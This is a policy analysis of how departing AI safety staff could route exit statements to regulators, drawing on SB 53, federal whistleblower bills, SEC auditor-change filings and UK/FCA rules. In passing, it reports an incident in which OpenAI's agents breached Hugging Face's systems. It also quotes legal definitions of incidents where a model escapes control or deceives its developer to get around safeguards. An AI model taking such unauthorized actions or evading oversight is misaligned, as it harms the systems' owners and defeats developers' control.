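# Public versus confidential routing of departing AI safety staff's statements to regulators

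## Exit statements and the bodies that can receive them today

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, as the law under discussion defines it. Such companies employ safety staff, people whose job is to test for, assess, reduce or report serious risks from an AI developer's models, before and after release. Some of them resign over what they find or how their employer responds to it. Others lose their jobs in disputes where the company and the employee give different reasons. A legislature that wants to learn from these departures could invite or require departing safety staff to write an exit statement, which explains whether, and why, safety concerns played a part in the departure.

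A law on exit statements has to settle whether anyone must write one (the duty) and who receives it, in what form and when (the routing). A state could require every departing evaluator to file and keep the filings confidential, or it could require nothing and publish whatever departing staff chose to send. Public filings and confidential reports both go to an authority. Everyone can read a public filing on or soon after the day it is filed, while the authority may use a confidential report but generally may not disclose it. A law can also split one statement between these routes, or withhold part of it until some condition is met.

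Exit statements are similar to whistleblower reports, but the trigger differs. A whistleblower reports because she believes something is dangerous or illegal, whereas an employee with a duty to file an exit statement would write one because she is leaving, and might say only that she found a better job and had no concerns. US law on such disclosures is almost entirely whistleblower law, so for now anyone who wants to send an exit statement to an authority has to fit it into a whistleblower channel, and gets legal protection only if its content qualifies.

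### How people who leave speak now

Most departing staff who explain why they left do so publicly, in whatever form they choose. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team working on the control of very capable AI, posted his reasons on X when he left in 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2025). In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter. Its main complaint, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), was that confidentiality agreements kept the signatories quiet and ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

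Sometimes a company and a departing employee give the public incompatible accounts of the departure. CNN (2026) described the case of Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive whom OpenAI fired after she opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague and that the firing had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. She called the discrimination accusation false. A rule that applied only to resignations would not cover her, which is a good reason for the definition of an exit statement to include every kind of departure.

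David Robinson's departure from OpenAI is an especially considered example of the public route. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) reports that Robinson had spent three and a half years at the company and led the safety reports for 12 launches. He also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published policy on severe risks, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. He explained his resignation in an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026, a few weeks after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a public warning.

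Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's argument that OpenAI works by trial and error, looking for problems and improving its guardrails afterwards, and that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" which grow as the systems become more capable. He pointed to an incident in which OpenAI's agents had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He wanted the kind of redundancy used in nuclear power plants and busy airports, and doubted that new rules and legislation would be enough. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. A week later Robinson made the same case in a public radio interview, published as *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026).

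By the definition above, the essay is an exit statement with no routing. Robinson chose the outlet, the date and the topics. Nobody had given him a list of questions to answer, though 爱范儿 reported calls online for every such post to disclose how much stock the author held and had sold. An official who wanted to know what happened during any of those 12 launches would still have had to ask him.

### California

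The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It forbids them from using a policy or contract to stop a "covered employee" from making certain disclosures, and from retaliating if the employee makes one. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows either a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the AI transparency act that SB 53 created.

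The danger ground is hard to meet. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, from a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or from the model escaping its developer's or user's control.

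Reporting a breach will often be easier than reporting a catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An employee who sees her company skip a step that its framework promises can therefore report a breach without having to argue that 50 people could die.

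The law covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." That definition fits an evaluator well, and probably someone in Robinson's job, but it leaves out an engineer who notices something alarming while training a model. It also leaves out contractors, whom an earlier version of the bill included, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research group LawAI. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrowing to late amendments. An older law, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, still protects employees outside the definition when they report legal violations to a government agency or inside the company. As LawAI points out, it does not protect someone who reports a grave danger that breaks no rule.

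SB 53 also limits who may receive the disclosure to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, and another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Journalists and the general public are not included. Employees can make these reports through an existing state whistleblower hotline. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and share the disclosures with officers and directors every quarter.

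Reports from covered employees to the Attorney General are exempt from California's public records law. The California Legislature explained in the statute that publishing details from these reports could put people at risk or hamper the handling of an incident. The Attorney General may share them with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies after weighing risks to trade secrets and security. From January 1, 2027, the office must also produce an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information. California has thus already chosen confidential routing for whistleblower reports by safety staff, with public access limited to the annual summary. The statute requires companies, but not the Attorney General, to update the person who reported.

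It is unclear whether any of this covers people who have already left. The definition covers "an employee," and the statute does not mention former employees. A court might read the word to include them, since a company can still punish someone after her last day by suing her or withholding equity. It might equally conclude that the Legislature defined the class narrowly on purpose. The ban on silencing contracts helps somewhat, because a covered employee who is given an exit agreement is still an employee when she signs it. A careful lawyer would tell her to send her report to the Attorney General before she leaves, but many people will want to write an exit statement only after they have left.

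### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are the other two state laws aimed at frontier developers. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), the legislators behind all three laws refer to them as enacted. The New York and Illinois acts may not copy California's provisions on staff reports. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS found whistleblower protections in most but not all of the frontier AI regimes it compared.

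The general whistleblower laws of both states offer firmer protection. LawAI explains that Illinois protects any employee who discloses information in the good-faith belief that it concerns an activity posing "a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety." That standard has no minimum number of deaths and is not limited to safety staff. According to Sayidali and colleagues, New York is also an exception among the states because its law covers more than reports of legal violations. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law also counts former employees as employees, while SB 53 leaves their status open. An evaluator who has left a New York office may therefore be better protected than one who has left a San Francisco office, even though California wrote a statute with such evaluators in mind.

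### The federal proposals

Several measures are pending in Congress, and they differ mainly in whether they create a place to send reports or protect the people who send them.

| Measure | Latest known status | Channel for reports | Protection for the reporter | People who have left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Pending, July 2026 | Existing agencies, Congress and internal channels | Yes | Covered |
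| Defense-bill amendment 6115 | Introduced June 2026 | Much the same | Yes | Much the same |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026, since revised | New confidential mechanism at the Commerce Department | None in the July text | Can report as members of the public |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline, November 2026 | Incident reporting, details to come | Not mentioned in the announcement | Not mentioned in the announcement |

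Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) analyze the bill in detail in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, written for a group that supports AI insiders. The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. It would protect reports to a supervisor, the US Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress, and would bar employers from using a nondisclosure agreement against someone who had made such a report. It would not protect disclosure to the public. Gitau and colleagues want to add that protection for cases where other reporting has failed or would be futile, or where the danger is imminent and serious. Reports the bill already protects may still become public, since a member of Congress who receives one may well decide to talk about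 it.

The bill protects reports of a substantial and specific danger only if the company has also failed "to appropriately respond" to it, a phrase that Gitau and colleagues call unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. They expect employers to cite any response, however cosmetic, as a defense. The bill's other ground for protection covers only violations of federal law, so it would not protect a report that a company had broken SB 53.

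In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. The amendment becomes law only if it stays in the bill's final text.

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which included employee whistleblower protections, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. Representative Jay Obernolte and his cosponsors introduced the oversight provisions separately as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The July text, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would have an Under Secretary of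 Commerce set up a way for a developer "or member of the public" to report a critical safety incident confidentially. Only officials with a specific need to know would see the reports. The Under Secretary would have to review reports from developers but "may review" those from the public, which includes anyone who has left a developer.

Critics immediately objected that the July text created this channel but left out the draft's protections for employees who might use it. The sponsors have since revised the bill, so the criticism may not apply to the current wording. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that in August one cosponsor, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a September markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill. He also wanted new language on containing AI systems, in response to the Hugging Face incident.

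The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. Three representatives released an outline on November 19, 2026. Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes plans for safety frameworks, incident reporting and more transparency from developers. The sponsors are still asking outside experts for comments on the text, so a proposal on exit statements could probably find a place here more easily than in the other measures. Those have little time left, because any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 has to start again.

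SB 53, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act and the July text of FRONTIER do not require anyone to make an exit statement. Under each, individuals decide whether to report anything.

### An evaluator's statement

Suppose an evaluator works for a large frontier developer in California. Her job is to run dangerous-capability tests, which check whether a model can do something seriously harmful, such as guide a novice through making a weapon. She has planned ten days of testing for a new model. To keep a release date, the company gives her three. She objects, the company releases the model anyway, and she resigns. Her exit statement has four parts:

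1. her role and the fact of her departure;
2. the fact that she and the company disagreed over testing;
3. the results of the tests she did run;
4. the method that drew the dangerous capability out of the model.

If she writes to the Attorney General before her last day, her protection under SB 53 depends on the company's published framework. If the framework promises ten days of testing, or sets some standard that three days plainly cannot meet, she can report a breach and the statute protects her. If it is vague about the length of tests, she must rely on the danger ground, which requires reasonable cause to believe in a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. She might have found evidence of that danger in the seven days of testing she lost. The more severely a company cuts a test, the harder it becomes for the tester to qualify for protection on this ground.

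The incident channels suit her even less well. California's Office of Emergency Services accepts reports of critical safety incidents from members of the public, and the FRONTIER mechanism would do the same. Both define a critical safety incident as something that has already gone wrong with a model: someone has gained unauthorized access to its weights, or the model has caused catastrophic harm, slipped out of control, or deceived its developer to get around safeguards. California's definition also generally requires someone to have been hurt. The evaluator could describe a rushed test on the form, but a missing precaution doesn't meet either definition.

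If Congress passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, it would cover her after she left. She would still face the argument that a three-day test was an appropriate response to the danger, and a breach of the company's framework under SB 53 would not violate federal law.

Finally, if she published her statement, as Robinson did, neither SB 53 nor the federal whistleblower bill would protect her, whichever of the four parts she printed. A single sentence saying that she had left after a disagreement over testing would be as unprotected as step-by-step instructions for getting weapons advice out of the model. In a report to the Attorney General, both would be fully protected if the report as a whole qualified. Protection under both measures depends on who receives the disclosure and how serious the allegation is, not on how much harm it would do for the public to read a particular part.

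## How an auditor's departure becomes a public filing

SB 53 and the federal proposals let departing staff decide whether to report. Company law is stricter about auditors, the outside accounting firms that check a company's financial statements. When a company listed in the United States loses its auditor, it must announce the change within days, disclose any serious disagreements, and ask the auditor to state publicly whether it agrees with the company's account. The auditor's reply is called an Exhibit 16 letter, after its exhibit number in the filing. The company's filing and the auditor's letter are together probably the closest thing in US law to a compulsory public exit statement.

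### The company's announcement

A company must file a Form 8-K with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) when its auditor resigns, declines to stand for reappointment, or is dismissed. Listed companies use this form to report important events between their quarterly and annual reports, and anyone can read it. Item 4.01 of the form covers changes of auditor.

The SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual*, a staff guide to the filing rules, gives the deadline as four business days after the change. That deadline dates from August 2004, when new rules shortened the time allowed for most items on Form 8-K, according to Mondaq's *Transactional Securities Update* (2004). FindLaw's *SEC Accelerates and Expands Reporting of Significant Events on Form 8-K* explains that companies cannot extend it. They also cannot report the change in an annual report instead, even if they are about to file one,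 according to *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*, a checklist from the law firm Cooley.

Item 304 of Regulation S-K, an SEC rule in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Title 17*, lists what the company must disclose:

- whether the auditor resigned, declined to stand again or was dismissed, and on what date;
- whether the auditor's report on either of the past two years' accounts was adverse or qualified, or declined to give an opinion;
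- whether the board or its audit committee recommended or approved the change;
- any disagreements with the auditor in the last two fiscal years and the months since;
- any "reportable events" in the same period.

Nothing on this list requires the company to say why the auditor left. A company can omit that it switched firms to save money or to get a more pliable auditor, provided that it discloses any disagreements. Investors have to infer the motive from the disclosed facts. A law requiring exit statements would demand something that the SEC does not, because an exit statement is supposed to explain whether safety concerns played a part in a departure.

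For each disagreement, the company must describe the subject and say whether the board or audit committee discussed it with the auditor. It must also say whether it has authorized the old auditor to answer the new one's questions fully. The company may limit those answers, but it must publicly disclose and explain the limits.

The company has some reason to be accurate, because a section of securities law makes companies liable to investors for misleading filings. The instructions to the SEC's *Form 8-K* exempt two items from that section, those on financial results and selective disclosure, but not Item 4.01.

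### Disagreements and reportable events

Under Item 304, a disagreement must concern "accounting principles or practices, financial statement disclosure, or auditing scope or procedure." It must be serious enough that the auditor would have mentioned the subject in its report on the accounts if the matter had not been resolved to its satisfaction. It must also have occurred at the decision-making level, between the company staff responsible for the accounts and the accounting firm staff responsible for the audit report. The company has to disclose both resolved and unresolved disagreements, so it can't avoid disclosure by conceding at the last minute.

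Some warnings never turn into disagreements, because the company accepts them or the auditor leaves before anyone argues. Item 304 covers these as reportable events, of which there are four kinds:

1. The auditor told the company that it lacked the internal controls necessary to produce reliable accounts.
2. The auditor told the company that it could no longer rely on management's representations, or was unwilling to be associated with the accounts management had prepared.
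3. The auditor told the company that it needed to expand the audit significantly, or that it had found information which, on further investigation, might undermine the accounts or its trust in management. It then left, or for some other reason did not do the extra work.
4. The auditor told the company that it had found information which it concluded materially affected the fairness or reliability of the accounts or of an earlier audit report, and it left before the company had resolved the issue to its satisfaction.

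Under SEC staff guidance (SEC, 2011), the period covered runs to the day the auditor leaves, not just to the end of the last full quarter. A "material weakness" in controls is one that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement. It counts as a reportable event under the first heading even if the company has since fixed it, but a lesser "significant deficiency" does not. The company must state expressly when there were no disagreements, but it does not have to state when there were no reportable events.

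The third kind of event closely resembles the case of the evaluator whose company cut her testing from ten days to three. She told her employer that the planned tests were necessary, the company released the model without them, and she left. She can describe this accurately without showing that the model is dangerous. An auditor in her position would not have to prove that the accounts were wrong either, because Item 304 treats the unfinished work as reportable in itself. Under SB 53's danger ground, however, the missing tests weaken her case.

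### The auditor's letter

The company must give the auditor a copy of its disclosures by the day it files them. It must also ask the auditor for a letter, addressed to the SEC, stating whether the auditor agrees with the company's statements and, if not, where it disagrees. The auditor sends the letter to the company, which files it as an exhibit.

If the letter is not ready when the company files its Form 8-K, the company must ask for it as promptly as possible, so that it can file the letter within ten business days. Once the letter arrives, the company must file it within two business days, even if the ten-day period has longer to run. An auditor that needs more time for a full reply may send an interim letter setting out its main concerns, which the company must also file within two business days. If everyone meets these deadlines, both accounts are public within fourteen business days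 of the departure.

An ordinary change of auditor produces a routine filing. PLI, a legal education organization, reproduced one from September 2008 on its blog. The company reported no disagreements or reportable events, gave its outgoing auditor, KPMG, a copy of its disclosure, and attached KPMG's letter. It also announced in the filing that it had hired PricewaterhouseCoopers.

Suppose a software company dismisses its auditor on a Monday. On Friday it files a Form 8-K that mentions one disagreement, over whether to count a large contract as revenue in the year of signing, and says the two sides resolved it. In a letter made public a week later, the auditor confirms the date and subject of the dispute but says it never accepted the company's treatment of the contract. It adds that it had asked to examine other contracts and lost the job before it could. An investor who reads both documents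 still doesn't know who is right, but she and the SEC can see which facts are in dispute and ask the company about them.

The company must ask for a letter, but Item 304 does not oblige the auditor to write one. If the auditor declines, the company should say so in the Form 8-K, according to staff guidance in the SEC's *Item 4.01 Changes in Registrant's Certifying Accountant* (2008). Readers then know that the auditor has not endorsed the company's account, but not whether it objects or simply wants no further involvement. If the company later amends its account, the SEC's manual requires an updated letter addressing the new version. A confidential report to the SEC under Section 10A, which deals with illegal acts that auditors discover, does not replace the public letter, according to the rule published by FindLaw.

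The company's duties continue after the letter. The law firm Perkins Coie notes that hiring a replacement is a separate reportable event. If the company consulted the new auditor about the disputed matter before hiring it, the company must disclose this and summarize the advice, which makes it harder to shop around for an agreeable opinion in secret. If the company accounts for similar transactions in the same fiscal year or the next in a way that the old auditor would apparently have rejected, it must also disclose the effect of using the old auditor's method, where the difference is material.

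Because every company answers the same questions, outsiders can compare the answers. Audit Analytics' *Auditor Changes Database* covers changes since 2000 and records whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed and whether it agreed with the company's disclosure. Building an equivalent database from the essays and social media posts of departing AI researchers would require many judgment calls. The US government's investor guide *How to Read an 8-K* mentions auditor news as something that "could raise a red flag," though such a flag is only a reason to look further.

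### Directors who resign

Form 8-K has a similar procedure for individuals, but only for board members. Item 5.02(a) applies when a director resigns or refuses to stand for re-election because of a disagreement "on any matter relating to the registrant's operations, policies or practices," and an executive officer knows about the disagreement. It also applies when a company removes a director for cause. The company must briefly describe the circumstances it believes led to the departure. The director receives a copy by the day of filing and may respond with a letter, which the company must file within two business days of receiving it.

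A director's disagreement can cover a much wider range of subjects than an auditor's. A director who resigned because the company released a model too early would clearly have a disagreement about its operations or policies, and she wouldn't need to cite any technical standard.

Item 5.02 treats the director's own writing less carefully. The company must file a copy of any written correspondence she has sent it about the circumstances of her departure, whatever its length or content. The evaluator's statement included the method that drew the dangerous capability out of the model. On a form modelled on Item 304, the company would disclose the departure and the dispute over testing, and nobody would have a reason to describe the method. If a law copied Item 5.02 instead, and the evaluator included the method in her resignation letter, the company would have to publish it.

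The form requires much less when a senior officer leaves. Under Item 5.02(b), the company has to disclose only the departure and its date when it loses a chief executive, president, or principal financial, accounting or operating officer. The same rule covers other "named executive officers," whose pay the company must report individually. If a chief executive resigned in protest at the company's safety record, the company would have to file, but the filing could be one sentence long.

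Mondaq's *SEC Staff Comments on Director Resignation Form 8-K Timeliness* describes an exchange in which SEC staff questioned whether a company had reported a director's resignation on time, and notes that it can be hard to tell when the duty to report begins. A rule for AI staff would need to specify whether the reporting period starts when someone gives notice or on their last day, because the two may be months apart.

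### The British statement of reasons

Under sections 519 to 525 of the UK's Companies Act 2006, the auditor acts first and the company second. An auditor that leaves a "public interest company" (a bank, an insurer, or a company whose securities trade on a UK regulated market) must send the company a statement of its reasons, whenever and for whatever reason it leaves. If the auditor thinks shareholders or creditors should know about any matters connected with its departure, the statement must give details. Failing to send the statement is a criminal offence punishable by a fine, and a resignation from such a company does not take effect without it.

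An auditor of any other company need not write if it leaves at the normal end of its term, or if it has nothing to draw to anyone's attention and leaves for certain routine reasons, such as the company no longer needing an audit.

The auditor sends the statement to the company and, at the same time, to the relevant audit authority. The company then has 14 days either to send copies to everyone entitled to receive its accounts, including the shareholders, or to apply to a court. If the auditor hears of no application within 21 days of sending the statement, the auditor has another seven days to send a copy to the registrar of companies, who keeps the public register. When an auditor leaves before the usual time, the company must generally also tell the audit authority within 28 days why it believes the auditor left. If the company agrees with the auditor's statement, it can do this by endorsing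 it.

If the court is satisfied that the auditor is using the statement "to secure needless publicity for defamatory matter," it directs that the company need not circulate it, and may order the auditor to pay some or all of the company's costs. The company must still tell the people who would have received the statement what the court decided. If the court refuses to give that direction, the company must circulate the statement within 14 days.

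The audit authority has its copy whether or not the application succeeds. A successful application therefore turns the public statement into something close to a confidential report, and the law limits further disclosure by the accounting authorities to which the audit authority may forward it. The ground for an application is narrow, and these sections give the court no power to stop circulation because a statement contains trade secrets or would embarrass the company.

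| | US auditor | US director who resigns over a disagreement | Auditor of a UK public interest company |
|---|---|---|---|
| First account | Company's | Company's, with any letter the director has already sent | Auditor's |
| Must the person or firm leaving write? | No | No | Yes |
| Subject | Accounting and audit matters | Operations, policies or practices | Reasons for leaving and matters of concern to shareholders or creditors |
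| Timing | Company within 4 business days, auditor normally within 10 more | Company within 4 business days, director's reply within 2 of receipt | Authority at once, shareholders normally within 14 days, register within 28 |
| Built-in way to stop publication | None | None | Court order on defamatory matter |

Requiring auditors to explain their departure has not guaranteed that they do so candidly. Under the Companies Act 1985, departing auditors had to disclose only circumstances they thought shareholders or creditors should hear about. *Shareholder involvement*, a policy proposal from ICAEW, the accountants' institute for England and Wales, reported concerns that shareholders in listed companies might be missing critical information as a result. The current law removes some of that discretion, since the auditor of a listed company must now always give reasons. Yet Sir Donald Brydon's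 2019 review of auditing still made recommendations on these statements, according to a bulletin from the FRC, the UK's audit regulator. ICAEW has since published advice, *Driving more informative auditor resignation statements*, which suggests that the statements are still not informative enough. An AI researcher legally required to give a reason for leaving could also write only that she wants to pursue other opportunities.

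### What a drafter could copy

The most useful feature of the US procedure is that the company commits itself to an account and the auditor may then contradict it. The auditor can write a short letter saying, for example, that paragraph three is wrong, instead of composing an accusation from scratch. A departing researcher would find such a letter easier to write than an essay like Robinson's, and readers would find it easier to compare with the company's version.

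One drawback of a company-first rule is that it could put an accusation on the official public record before the employee had replied. OpenAI, for example, said that it fired Ryan Beiermeister for discriminating against a colleague, which she denied. Britain's rule that the person leaving writes first avoids this problem, but it requires the person with fewer resources to start the process. One fix would be to give the employee the company's draft several days before filing and publish both accounts together. Another would be to have the company answer only set questions, such as whether the employee had raised a safety objection in writing, and leave allegations about the employee's conduct out of the filing.

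Set questions also limit how much sensitive material anyone has reason to publish. The SEC has used a more direct method for cyberattacks. Item 1.05 of Form 8-K (reproduced in Holland & Knight, 2023) requires companies to report material incidents but lets them omit technical detail that would impede their response. A similar instruction could let a public filing disclose the dispute without revealing the evaluator's method. A length limit would also help. An old version of the auditor rule for small companies, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2008), expected an auditor's rebuttal in an annual report to stay within 200 words.

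Short deadlines are easy to copy and probably worth it, because a researcher's objection to a model launch is most useful while the company can still change something. A deadline of four business days also leaves little time to negotiate a meaningless statement, although a company that expects a departure could start negotiating before the four days begin.

A legislature could have a firm and its former auditor each explain the auditor's departure without adopting the SEC's public filing requirement. *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 10 § 280.601* requires certain licensed firms to send California's commissioner a letter about a change of accountant and any disagreements, and to ask the former accountant for a letter of its own. US futures firms must also notify their regulators of such a change in writing within 15 business days, under rules that PwC reproduces.

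### How far a researcher resembles an auditor

An auditor is a firm with many clients, so it can usually survive losing one, and its letter carries the firm's name. A researcher has one employer and signs in her own name. She may also have worked on a model with several others and seen only part of the evidence, whereas the auditor was responsible for an opinion on the accounts as a whole.

The comparison is even more awkward for individual employees of the accounting firm. If a junior auditor becomes convinced that a client's revenue figures are false, fails to persuade her superiors, and quits, her resignation triggers no Form 8-K. The firm is still the company's auditor, and her disagreement was not between the people responsible for the accounts and those responsible for the audit report. Many safety researchers are more like this junior employee than like the firm. Item 304 is therefore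 at most a precedent for requiring a filing when someone responsible for a safety judgment leaves, not whenever anyone who worked on safety does.

Auditors and companies also argue from a shared set of accounting principles, so Item 304 can require a company to work out what its accounts would have looked like under the old auditor's method. Nobody can do this for AI safety tests. If the evaluator had run all ten days of testing, she might have found a serious danger or nothing at all, and there is no agreed formula for quantifying the effect of the seven missing days. The definition of a disagreement also depends on whether the dispute was serious enough to appear in the audit report, and the researcher has no equivalent report in which she is entitled to record a dispute.

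A company's published safety framework could fill part of this gap. A law might define a disagreement as a dispute over whether the company had followed its framework or completed its planned tests. The dispute would count only if it would have led the responsible person to refuse to approve the safety report for a launch. This definition would suit a company that gave its evaluators the power to refuse, but a company could escape it by giving nobody that power or by writing a framework too vague to break. The concept of a reportable event looks more promising, because it requires only a record that a staff member asked for further work and the company did not do it. Disputes over what she asked for would remain, but they would concern documents.

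The number of filings would also differ. A listed company has one principal auditor, so a change is unusual enough to announce. A frontier developer may employ many safety staff, and some will leave every month for reasons that don't concern the public. Many filings that report no concerns could make one that raises a concern harder to notice. But a public record of uneventful departures could also make an objection stand out, as it does in the auditor database. Which effect is stronger would probably depend on how narrowly the law defined safety staff.

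Finally, a listed company must have an auditor, so it has to replace one that leaves, and the replacement can ask its predecessor what went wrong. An AI developer that loses an evaluator can leave the post empty. To create the same pressure, someone drafting a rule for developers would have to add a separate requirement, such as making the company state who took over the work and whether the departing evaluator was free to talk to that person.

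### Whether Anthropic would have to report a researcher's departure

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), so it now has to file Forms 8-K. Jacob Coxon left with a public warning in September, before the listing. If a researcher in his position resigned today, no item on the form would require Anthropic to report it. Item 4.01 concerns outside accountants, and Item 5.02 covers only directors and the most senior officers. If a head of safety were a named executive officer, Anthropic would have to report her departure, but only the fact and date of it. It would have to describe a disagreement only if she also sat on the board and left her seat because of that disagreement.

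Two other items could incidentally apply to a departure. Item 2.05 covers employee termination plans that will result in material charges, so closing a large safety department might qualify. The company would have to disclose the estimated cost and the facts and circumstances leading to the decision, but the employees would have no right of reply. Item 1.05 could apply if a researcher left over a material cyberattack. The filing would describe the attack, but the company would not have to mention the researcher.

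Item 8.01, for "other events," lets a company report anything it chooses. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) counted 41 companies that had disclosed cyber incidents on Form 8-K since April 2024, 26 of them under this voluntary item rather than the mandatory one. Anthropic could use it to respond to a researcher's public criticism, but would have little reason to disclose criticism that nobody else had heard. The researcher could not make the company attach her reply.

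The SEC could in principle add a Form 8-K item for departures of safety staff, with a right of reply modelled on the Exhibit 16 letter. But Form 8-K exists to inform investors, and a developer with no publicly traded securities generally does not file it. A duty that covered every frontier developer would have to come from an AI law, which would borrow only the procedure from the SEC.

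## How the FCA, the SEC and EU authorities receive reports in confidence

Form 8-K and the auditor's letter make a dispute public. Financial regulators also collect a good deal of information about departures and misconduct that they do not publish, and the European Commission has opened a confidential reporting channel for people who work in AI.

Some of these systems require reports and others only permit them. If the law requires a firm or person to notify the authority whenever a certain event occurs, failing to do so is itself a breach, which the authority can look for. Under a voluntary system, the authority hears only from people who know about the channel and trust it. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) quotes an AI company employee who "had no knowledge of available whistleblower mechanisms" in government and thought that using them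 would have breached confidentiality agreements. A voluntary channel such as SB 53's is of little use to someone in that position.

### What a British firm must tell the FCA

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises the conduct of banks, investment firms and other financial businesses in the UK. People in certain senior jobs, such as chief executive or head of compliance, need a regulator's approval before they start. When an FCA-approved senior manager leaves such a job for good, the firm must send the FCA a notice, Form C, within ten business days. The FCA Handbook's *SUP 10C.14 Changes to an FCA-approved person's details* gives resignation, dismissal, retirement and death as examples, so firms must file the form even for routine departures.

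The FCA expects to hear sooner if the circumstances are doubtful. The Handbook describes a Form C as "qualified" if it contains information of any of these kinds:

- the firm has dismissed or suspended the manager;
- the manager resigned while the firm, the FCA or another regulatory body was investigating her;
- the information otherwise reasonably suggests that the FCA might change its view of whether she is fit for such a job;
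- the firm is reporting disciplinary action against her, or grounds for withdrawing her approval.

The firm must alert the FCA as soon as practicable after learning that it will send a qualified form, and within one business day where possible. It can phone, but it has to reach its usual supervisor, and a voicemail is unlikely to count. The form requires little narrative. The Bank of England's *Form C* (2020) has tick boxes for reasons such as redundancy, retirement and dismissal, and a space to specify any other reason.

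These triggers all concern the manager's own record. Suppose a bank's head of compliance warns the board about money laundering, the board ignores her, and she resigns. No trigger applies, because the bank did not dismiss her, nobody is investigating her, and nothing she did casts doubt on her fitness. The bank therefore has ten business days to send an ordinary form. If she had resigned during an investigation into her expenses, the FCA would expect a phone call by the next day. A law that copied these triggers for AI developers would give the regulator faster notice of staff whom the company accuses of misconduct than of staff who object to its conduct. For safety staff, it would make more sense to require urgent notice instead when someone leaves with an unresolved safety objection on record.

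The FCA has other ways to learn about the money laundering. Its rules require firms to tell it anything the FCA would reasonably expect to know, and senior managers have a similar personal duty. The head of compliance may therefore have had to inform the FCA herself before she left. In practice, the FCA relies on both the firm and the manager for information about the firm, but only on the firm for information about the manager.

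A firm must file these notices with the FCA whatever it agreed with the departing manager when the job ended, and the Handbook warns firms not to enter into agreements that could conflict with this duty. Failing to disclose relevant information may also be a criminal offence. This rule is probably the easiest part of the British system to transfer to AI. An AI company that had to file a notice regardless would gain less from making its staff sign confidentiality agreements.

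The FCA receives much less detail about more junior staff. Firms generally report these employees' breaches of its conduct rules once a year, in aggregate. Goodwin's *FCA Revisions to the SMCR Regime* (2026) describes an exception for people doing a senior manager's job without yet having FCA approval, whose breaches firms must report as soon as reasonably practicable. A frontier developer with a large safety department could follow a similar pattern, with individual notices for the few people who approve launches and annual totals for everyone else.

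Outsiders see only part of what the firm knows. The FCA publishes a directory of certain financial staff, and firms must update it within seven business days when a listed person leaves, according to ACA Group's *FCA SM&CR Reforms Go Live*. A customer can see that an adviser has left, but not why. A prospective employer can find out more by requesting a regulatory reference, a report from the old employer on matters such as past misconduct. The FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) cuts the time for answering such requests from six weeks to four.

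### What the FCA may pass on

Individuals can also report to the FCA on their own initiative, before or after they leave a firm, and can do so anonymously. UK employment law protects workers who give the FCA relevant information that they reasonably believe to be substantially true and in the public interest to disclose. Individuals have no deadline for reporting and do not have to send their employer a copy.

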